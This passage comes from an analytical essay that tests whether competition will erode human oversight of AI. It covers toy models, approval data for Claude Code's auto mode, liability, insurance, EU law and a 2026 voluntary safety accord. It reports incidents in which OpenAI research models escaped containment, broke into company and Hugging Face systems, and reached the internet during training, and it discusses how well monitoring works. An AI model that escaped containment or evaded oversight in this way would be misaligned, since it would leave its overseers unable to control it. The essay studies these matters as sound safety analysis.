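In Duvenaud's argument, the trait is political participation, its effect is on national strength, and the beneficiary is the state. The feedback mechanism is rivalry between states, which he says favoured participation while participation made states stronger, and will favour excluding people if their participation makes states weaker. Because he uses the same mechanism to explain the past and predict the future, evidence that rivalry produced democracy would also be some evidence for his forecast.

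He doesn't explain how the rivalry works. States seldom disappear, so simple elimination is unlikely to have had much effect. Rulers might have copied stronger neighbours, or granted rights after losing a war, and these processes would run at very different speeds. Duvenaud also says in the same interview that selection between cultures has weakened, because people are richer and share a global culture. He mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect that by his account rejected violence and sex, and no longer exists. If wealth now protects groups whose customs put them at a competitive disadvantage, it might also protect a rich democracy whose politics do the same.

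Duvenaud thinks being needed protects people more than oversight does. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, noting that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. That example also shows how little protection being needed can provide. It may explain why a government feeds people, but it can't explain the difference between North Korea and Norway, because both need farmers and soldiers.

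### A model with two teams

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant reduced the competitive argument to a model with two teams, A and B, each made up of AI systems and the people who are initially in charge. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask their AI to do the same for B, provided that they are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The participant predicts that A will survive and that its people will no longer be in charge.

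Part of this follows from the set-up. B's AI has to choose from a shorter list of plans, so if the teams start level and both AIs choose well:

power under B's best plan ≤ power under A's best plan

But the two sides can be equal, because B falls behind only if every one of the most powerful plans puts its people's control at risk. That is more likely if control means approving every decision than if it means being able to replace the AI next year.

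The rule that only one team survives matters just as much. If both teams can survive, and A grows by 5 per cent a week while B grows by 4 per cent, B still fades away, with its share of their combined power falling from a half to about 38 per cent after a year and 27 per cent after two. But if B's safeguards take a tenth of its power in the first week and it then grows as fast as A, its share stays at about 47 per cent. The model's conclusion therefore holds only if the contest has a single winner or the safeguards keep slowing B's growth.

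The prediction also depends on who benefits. Team A benefits from dropping the condition, but the people who gave the order lose their position. If they foresaw this, they would have a strong reason to add B's condition to their own instructions. The prediction is most plausible if they are short-sighted, don't mind losing control, or think that B will drop its condition too.

### Restatements from 2026

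Several papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions without relying on firms to fail. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is unstable because firms keep the gains from automation and pass the risk of catastrophe on to others. In the earlier example, a check that cost $50,000 a month prevented an average loss of $100,000. If customers and creditors bear 60 per cent of that loss, the check saves the firm only $40,000, and its managers will drop it even if they know the odds exactly. The firm still benefits, but the feedback now works through its managers' deliberate choice. The paper adds that automating junior work removes the training that teaches people to check senior work. This would make oversight harder to restore after a disaster.

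*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to public institutions, predicting that they will treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck. Each decision they hand over to AI leaves people less able to contest the next one. The argument assumes that institutions will notice what they spend on deliberation but overlook the damage from mistakes.

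Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, starts with individual users who can either check an AI system's answers or trust them. Trusting them saves each user time, but the habit can spread through imitation and institutional norms until everyone's standards of evidence have fallen and users are collectively worse off. The decline is nearly irreversible because nobody gains much by being the only person who checks, though Hila thinks better communication and stronger norms could prevent it.

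*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI. If such teams outcompete people working alone, even though their output reflects different values, important work could drift away from what people value. The people in the teams might still approve everything, so a survey that counted approvals would show no loss of oversight.

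In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the beneficiary is the state and the pressure comes from military rivals. Commanders replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI because refusing may look irresponsible. This explains the replacement mainly by its expected effects. Major wars are rare, so an army could rely for decades on a mistaken belief that unsupervised weapons work better.

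Mitchell and colleagues describe how oversight can weaken without competition. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, and people who rely on automation lose the skills they would need to notice its errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. These processes could weaken oversight in a monopoly or a government office as easily as in a competitive firm. They are a rival explanation for the loss of oversight, and they may take effect before competition does. If signers have stopped reading by the time competition leads a firm to abolish the second signature, the oversight was already lost.

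### When a functional claim is a forecast

The third colleague can compare firms that had the two-signature rule with firms that didn't and see which ones closed. Nobody can yet do this for institutions that AI systems have run for decades. Cohen's kind of evidence is missing too, because a consequence law needs many cases, including some where dropping oversight would bring no advantage. The claim therefore depends mostly on evidence of a mechanism, which a good correlation could sometimes replace in past cases.

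Hendrycks argues that people can make forecasts about AI without knowing how future AI will work, just as they predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity and developed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. Evolution is the better comparison, because Darwin knew of a general process without knowing its details, whereas astronomers could predict eclipses because they had records of many earlier ones. But to predict whether a species will evolve to be larger or smaller, a biologist has to know which traits its environment favors, not just that natural selection is at work. Similarly, a forecaster of AI has to know what customers, investors, insurers and governments will reward, and for how long.

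A forecast also needs a rate of spread. Someone explaining a trait that is already common can leave the rate vague, because the trait evidently had enough time to spread. But no result could ever count against the forecast that those who keep oversight will *eventually* lose, so anyone making it has to name the kind of oversight, the organizations and a date.

Opposing processes also matter more, because nobody knows yet which will win. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the loss of influence, extrapolate from present trends and leave out the conflict that such a loss would provoke. This is a little unfair, since they do discuss laws that would require human oversight. They expect these laws to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a law reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it. But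 they don't estimate the size of this incentive or compare it with the penalties a government could impose.

Jedlička also stresses that people react to predictions, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Voters who expect to lose control of AI might demand laws to prevent that loss. Managers who expect every rival to drop human oversight might drop it first. Oversight would then disappear as forecast even if firms without it never performed any better, and the functional explanation behind the forecast would be false.

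## Test the oversight claims against evidence

Competition can remove human oversight only if oversight slows organizations down, organizations that drop it do better, and their success makes them more common or leads others to copy them. These effects must also outweigh whatever leads organizations to keep people in charge. There is a good deal of evidence about how people supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), but much less about what then happens to the organizations that use them.

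### How many failures would make oversight pay

Suppose that firms with human oversight grow by 7 per cent a year and that 1 per cent of them fail each year. Firms without oversight grow by 10 per cent, and a share f of them fail. The first group's total business then grows by a factor of 1.07 × 0.99 = 1.0593 a year. Oversight wins if this is more than the other group's factor:

1.0593 > 1.10 × (1 − f)

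f > 1 − 1.0593/1.10 ≈ 3.7%

So oversight makes up for three points of lost growth if it prevents about 2.7 failures a year in every hundred firms.

If only 2 per cent of the unsupervised firms fail each year, firms with oversight lose their share of the industry's business, but slowly. By the odds formula used earlier for the two-signature rule, firms without oversight would take about 125 years to go from half of the business to 90 per cent, provided that no firm changes its practice. Meanwhile, their share of the *number* of firms would fall, because they still fail more often. If no new firms opened, they would make up only about 22 per cent of firms by the time they did 90 per cent of the business.

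The table starts with a hundred firms of each kind, all of size 1, and follows them for ten years.

| After ten years | With oversight, 1% fail | Without oversight, 2% fail | Without oversight, 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms still open | 90 | 82 | 60 |
| Size of each surviving firm | 1.97 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Total business | 178 | 212 | 155 |

Among surviving firms, those without oversight are about a third larger than those with it, whether oversight is winning or losing. A consultant who visited only the survivors would fall for the illusion Denrell described and recommend dropping oversight in both cases. Counting the failures would correct the mistake, but only after some years. A hundred firms with a true failure rate of 2 per cent will have four or more failures in about one year in seven, so one bad year isn't enough to establish whether the rate is above 3.7 per cent.

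### What approvals cost

The most detailed figures come from programming. Anthropic, an AI company, sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's site, that this oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

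In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous, the default for most individual and small-team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among business customers who adopted it, auto mode users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The company has an interest in this result, and early adopters may already have been more productive.

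Even if auto mode caused the whole difference, it would add less to a firm's growth than to its programmers' output. Suppose a firm spends a tenth of its budget on programming. If each programmer produces 25 per cent more, the firm can do the same work in 20 per cent fewer hours, a one-time saving of 2 per cent of its budget. To grow three points faster than its rivals every year, as in the break-even example, it would have to keep finding savings that firms with oversight could not.

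Oversight can also delay training at companies that develop AI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had paused frontier training (the training of its most advanced models) and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the isolated system meant to contain it. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI interrupted its work again from 20 September to 1 October 2026.

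These safeguards have real drawbacks, but nobody can work out a firm's growth rate from the drawbacks of particular safeguards. A company that pauses for a few weeks might lose a major customer, or it might lose nothing if it would have released the model in the same month anyway.

### What approvals catch

Whether a firm gains by dropping approvals also depends on how many mistakes the approvals prevent. In a coding study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

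Testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. This is the decline that Mitchell and colleagues described.

Testers refused only six commands that the automated check would have let through, so a firm that used both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 using the automated check alone. If each tester approval took even a few seconds, an employer would have paid for dozens or hundreds of approvals per session and received almost no extra protection.

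The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer would. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. If the system flagged one kind of session more readily than the other, these percentages would be a poor guide to how often each kind causes harm.

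People seem to pay attention when the question is worth their time. Users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. A firm could therefore stop asking users to approve single actions and lose very little, but it might lose a lot if it stopped asking them to review plans. The first change would benefit the firm with or without competitors.

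Firms that replaced staff with AI have sometimes regretted it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. That year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia also cancelled 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot and admitted it still needed the people.

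In both cases, the people were doing the work themselves, not checking an AI system's work, so the reversals are only indirect evidence about oversight. They show that reinforcement can bring people back quickly when customers notice the problem and complain. A firm that stops checking for a rare and ruinous error gets no complaints about it until the error happens.

### More reliable AI or more competition

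Oversight might also shrink because AI systems make fewer mistakes. In the previous section's example, a check cost $50,000 a month and caught a $10 million error that had a 1 per cent chance of occurring. If a better AI system reduces that chance to 0.4 per cent, the check prevents an average loss of only $40,000. A firm that cares only about its own average losses should then drop the check, even if it has no competitors.

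People are giving AI agents more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal website, new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions about 20 per cent of the time, and users with 750 or more sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Anthropic later reported that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

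Some of the evidence fits the reliability explanation. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the staff were also gaining experience, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from a better agent and how much from users trusting it more.

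Other evidence fits it less well. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and jc-aiwiki notes that they grew smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, concludes that people give the models less freedom than the models can handle. People seem to be gradually letting the software do more of what it could already do.

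The difference between new and experienced users also has more ordinary explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the difference may just come from users eventually changing that setting. Users with 750 sessions are also the ones who stayed. If people who dislike trusting an agent quit after twenty sessions, the remaining users would use automatic approval more often even if nobody had changed their mind.

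Experienced users also kept supervising. Their rate of interrupting Claude Code rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Instead of approving actions in advance, they stepped in when something looked wrong. Counting only approvals would make this look like a loss of oversight.

None of these explanations depends on competition between firms. To find out whether competition also contributes, a researcher would have to compare organizations that use the same AI system for the same work but face different amounts of competition. Suppose that after two years 60 per cent of firms in a crowded industry had dropped a certain check, and so had 55 per cent of local monopolies. Competition could then explain five percentage points of the change, while reliability, habit or convenience could explain most of it. If only 10 per cent of the monopolies had dropped the check, competition would be the better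 explanation.

A researcher could also watch what happens when an AI system gets worse. Firms that dropped a check because the system was reliable should restore it after a run of errors, while those that dropped it because their rivals had would have more reason to continue to leave it out.

### How the loss of oversight spreads

Dropping approvals saves time, but the saving explains the spread of the practice only if it leads more firms to adopt it. With Claude Code, the practice spreads fastest without this feedback, through the supplier's default settings. Once the supplier changed the default, new sessions on the affected plans ran in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The accounting software similarly spread the two-signature rule through an industry whether or not the rule was useful. Customers of the same supplier can change their practice in a few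 weeks without any firm going bankrupt or comparing results.

Competition may still have affected the supplier's decision, since a tool that keeps interrupting its users is harder to sell. Anthropic's staff could also draw on their own experience. Willison (2026) reports that when he asked how they run Claude Code safely, they told him almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

Some customers made the change deliberately. Garner Health, a health-care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because its engineers had grown tired of approving requests and were starting to bypass the checks. Gusto's managers were responding to the failure of human approval inside their own firm, not to a rival's success without it.

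Competition between AI companies can act through written policy. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the document that sets out its safeguards against severe risks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. One company's conduct could therefore lower another's standards before either had gained or lost a customer, though the clause isn't evidence that this has happened.

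OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves decisions about safeguards to particular people. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If the leaders lowered the safeguards because they expected to lose business otherwise, their expectation would explain the change even if they were wrong. An explanation by competitive selection would require evidence that companies with stricter safeguards actually lost business.

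### Liability, insurance and customers

Firms also have commercial reasons to keep people in charge. One is that they can be held liable for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

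Liability matters most when other people would otherwise bear the loss. If the courts make the firm in the earlier example bear more than half of its average loss of $100,000 a month, the $50,000 check becomes worthwhile. But liability stops working when the firm can't pay. If the firm has only $3 million, a $10 million error costs its owners at most $3 million, or $30,000 a month on average, so they still save money by dropping the check.

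Insurance could help with the harder problem, which is that most managers see a quiet year and conclude that they don't need the check. An insurer with a thousand customers like the firm in the example would see about ten errors a month and could estimate the risk quite accurately. It could then charge an unsupervised firm about $100,000 a month and a supervised firm very little, so managers would see the cost of the risk on every bill without having to imagine a disaster.

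Insurance can sustain human oversight only if firms have to buy it and insurers agree to cover the risk. A firm that can trade without insurance faces no pressure from insurers to keep people overseeing its systems. An insurer might also accept an automated check that catches more errors than people do, in which case insurance would support safety but not human oversight.

Customers can also slow a change. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, it initially left the mode optional for large organizations so their administrators had time to review it. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

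### Law and voluntary agreements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. This protects people's power to stop a system more than their power to approve each decision. But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biological features, the Act generally imposes a two-signature rule, under which two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

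A legal duty protects oversight only once it applies. The Act's rules were originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for systems such as those used in hiring until as late as December 2027. Kulveit and colleagues expected this kind of pressure on laws that cost firms money, although the proposal would only delay the rules, not repeal them.

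The law has also influenced how AI companies describe their practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that relates its safety practices to a Californian law on frontier AI and to the code of practice under the European Act. In a policy statement, the company also called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

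A company may ask for rules that will cost it money because a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being the only careful one. The capitalists in Van Parijs's example of the shorter working day faced a similar problem. A large company may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would find expensive, so asking for rules does not prove that a company cares about safety.

Voluntary agreements are meant to have the same effect without a law. On 3 December 2026, Trump administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for an AI accord. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards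 for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

The accord is not binding, as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes, quoting the news site Semafor. A company that ignored it might lose the government's goodwill or embarrass itself, but it would not break the law. Hiring a visiting auditor could also leave daily oversight unchanged, because the auditor's job is different from that of a person who can stop the company's systems.

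### An incident that led to more oversight

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a useful case because its oversight increased while it was competing hard. Most of the details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November.

In July a research model got past the barriers around it and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and releasing models. On 20 September another model found a limited route to the internet during training. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

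OpenAI has since set up a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers who wrote the program didn't include a way to halt it. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI's earlier *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

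The sequence fits Stinchcombe's loop quite well. An incident disturbed something the company wanted to keep steady, and the company strengthened the activity that protects it. The people in charge intended the effect, so Elster would call the explanation intentional, but actual results had shaped their beliefs.

The loop worked because neither incident destroyed the company. Managers can learn some of what a disaster would show them from a near miss that the company survives. If most serious AI failures come after smaller ones of the same kind, reinforcement could preserve oversight much better than the example of the quiet year suggests, but a firm can't learn from a first serious failure that destroys it.

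The company's structure may matter too. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can require measures to reduce risk. The company's agreements also require it to consider only its mission when it makes decisions about safety. These arrangements can protect oversight from impatient shareholders, but they don't stop customers from moving to a faster rival.

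### Rare disasters and oversight that nobody intends

Even without an insurer, regulator or cautious director to protect human oversight, competition could preserve it if unsupervised firms failed often enough. At steady failure rates, the break-even figure would be 3.7 per cent. But disasters involving AI may not come at a steady rate, because a fault in a system that many firms use could affect them all at once.

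Suppose that firms without oversight never fail in an ordinary year, but that once in thirty years, on average, a shared fault destroys 70 per cent of their business. Their average loss is about 2.3 per cent a year, which is below 3.7 per cent, but supervised business still grows more in the long run because losses compound. Over thirty years with one such disaster, each dollar of unsupervised business grows to 1.10³⁰ × 0.3, or about $5.23, while each dollar of supervised business grows to 1.0593³⁰, or about $5.63.

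The long run may take decades to arrive. There is about a 36 per cent chance that thirty years will pass without any disaster. In that case, if the two groups started with equal shares of the industry's business, the unsupervised firms would end up with about 76 per cent of it, and managers would have spent their careers watching those firms pull ahead.

Competitive selection can preserve oversight through such a period only if some firms keep it despite their results. Managers who learn from those results will drop it. The firms most likely to keep it are those that don't respond to results, perhaps because a founder copied the practice and nobody has questioned it since. So oversight against rare disasters could last without anyone intending it, but only if such firms exist and, as with the two-signature rule and its late forgery, the cost is low enough for them to survive until a disaster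 occurs.

Whether selection favors oversight would also depend on the disaster, because firms that supervise their AI systems must come through it in better shape than the others. If one firm's unsupervised system brings down the banks or the power grid, careful firms suffer along with careless ones, and oversight gives them no advantage. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, which may also be too few for selection to act on. For disasters that harm all firms alike, oversight is likely to last only if some people understand the danger and can act on that understanding for many years without seeing it confirmed.

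### Whether leaders would keep control for their own sake

Such people might have selfish reasons to act. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson grants that most citizens could lose influence once states and firms no longer need their work, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose it too. He says dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, and he asks why they would compete so hard that they gave up their own power. If their AI systems do what people want, these leaders can also rely on them for truthful warnings about where they are heading.

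Davidson thinks that the leaders could coordinate because there are so few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. A small example shows when this works. Suppose each of two leaders gains 3 a year while both keep oversight. A leader who drops it first gains 5 in that year, but then the other drops it as well and both gain 1 a year from then on. If a leader values each year's gain at a fraction d of the previous year's, keeping oversight is better when:

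3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

This holds when d is at least one half, so the leaders need to care only moderately about the future. But the example assumes that each can see what the other is doing and that there is always a next year. If the first to drop oversight gains a permanent lead, the other cannot retaliate and the agreement may collapse.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that someone who holds formal power may not keep real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how the government raises or spends it. Similarly, AI systems that serve a state or company may serve the institution rather than its leader. If they served a president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

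Another participant objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history of monarchy is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss of control. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't settle whether a leader could sign every decision and have no real influence over any of them.

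In a second reply, another of the paper's researchers accepts that leaders are selfish and argues that this is part of the problem. A leader might knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterwards. Once some leaders accept such bargains, the others have to compete with them in the short term or lose their influence early. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. A further reply is that political leaders often choose bad advisers today, so they may not listen to truthful AI even if it exists.

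Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of influential people instead of dozens. Each country would want to inspect the others' AI systems before trusting their promises, but none would allow it for fear of giving away an advantage. People might also adopt beliefs that made the loss of control seem harmless. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

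Davidson's argument is strongest for final control. It gives little reason to expect that people will go on approving individual decisions, because an owner can dismiss every clerk who checks invoices and still be able to replace the system that pays the invoices. Even if Davidson is right that owners and heads of state will keep their power, other people may lose theirs.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, although agreement could be difficult. By December six companies had accepted dates for auditors and internal controls, which suggests that a small group can at least agree on modest measures. A harder test will come if one of them misses a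 deadline and releases a better product as a result. If Davidson is right, the others will keep their controls and put pressure on that company, while his critics would expect them to start looking for exceptions.
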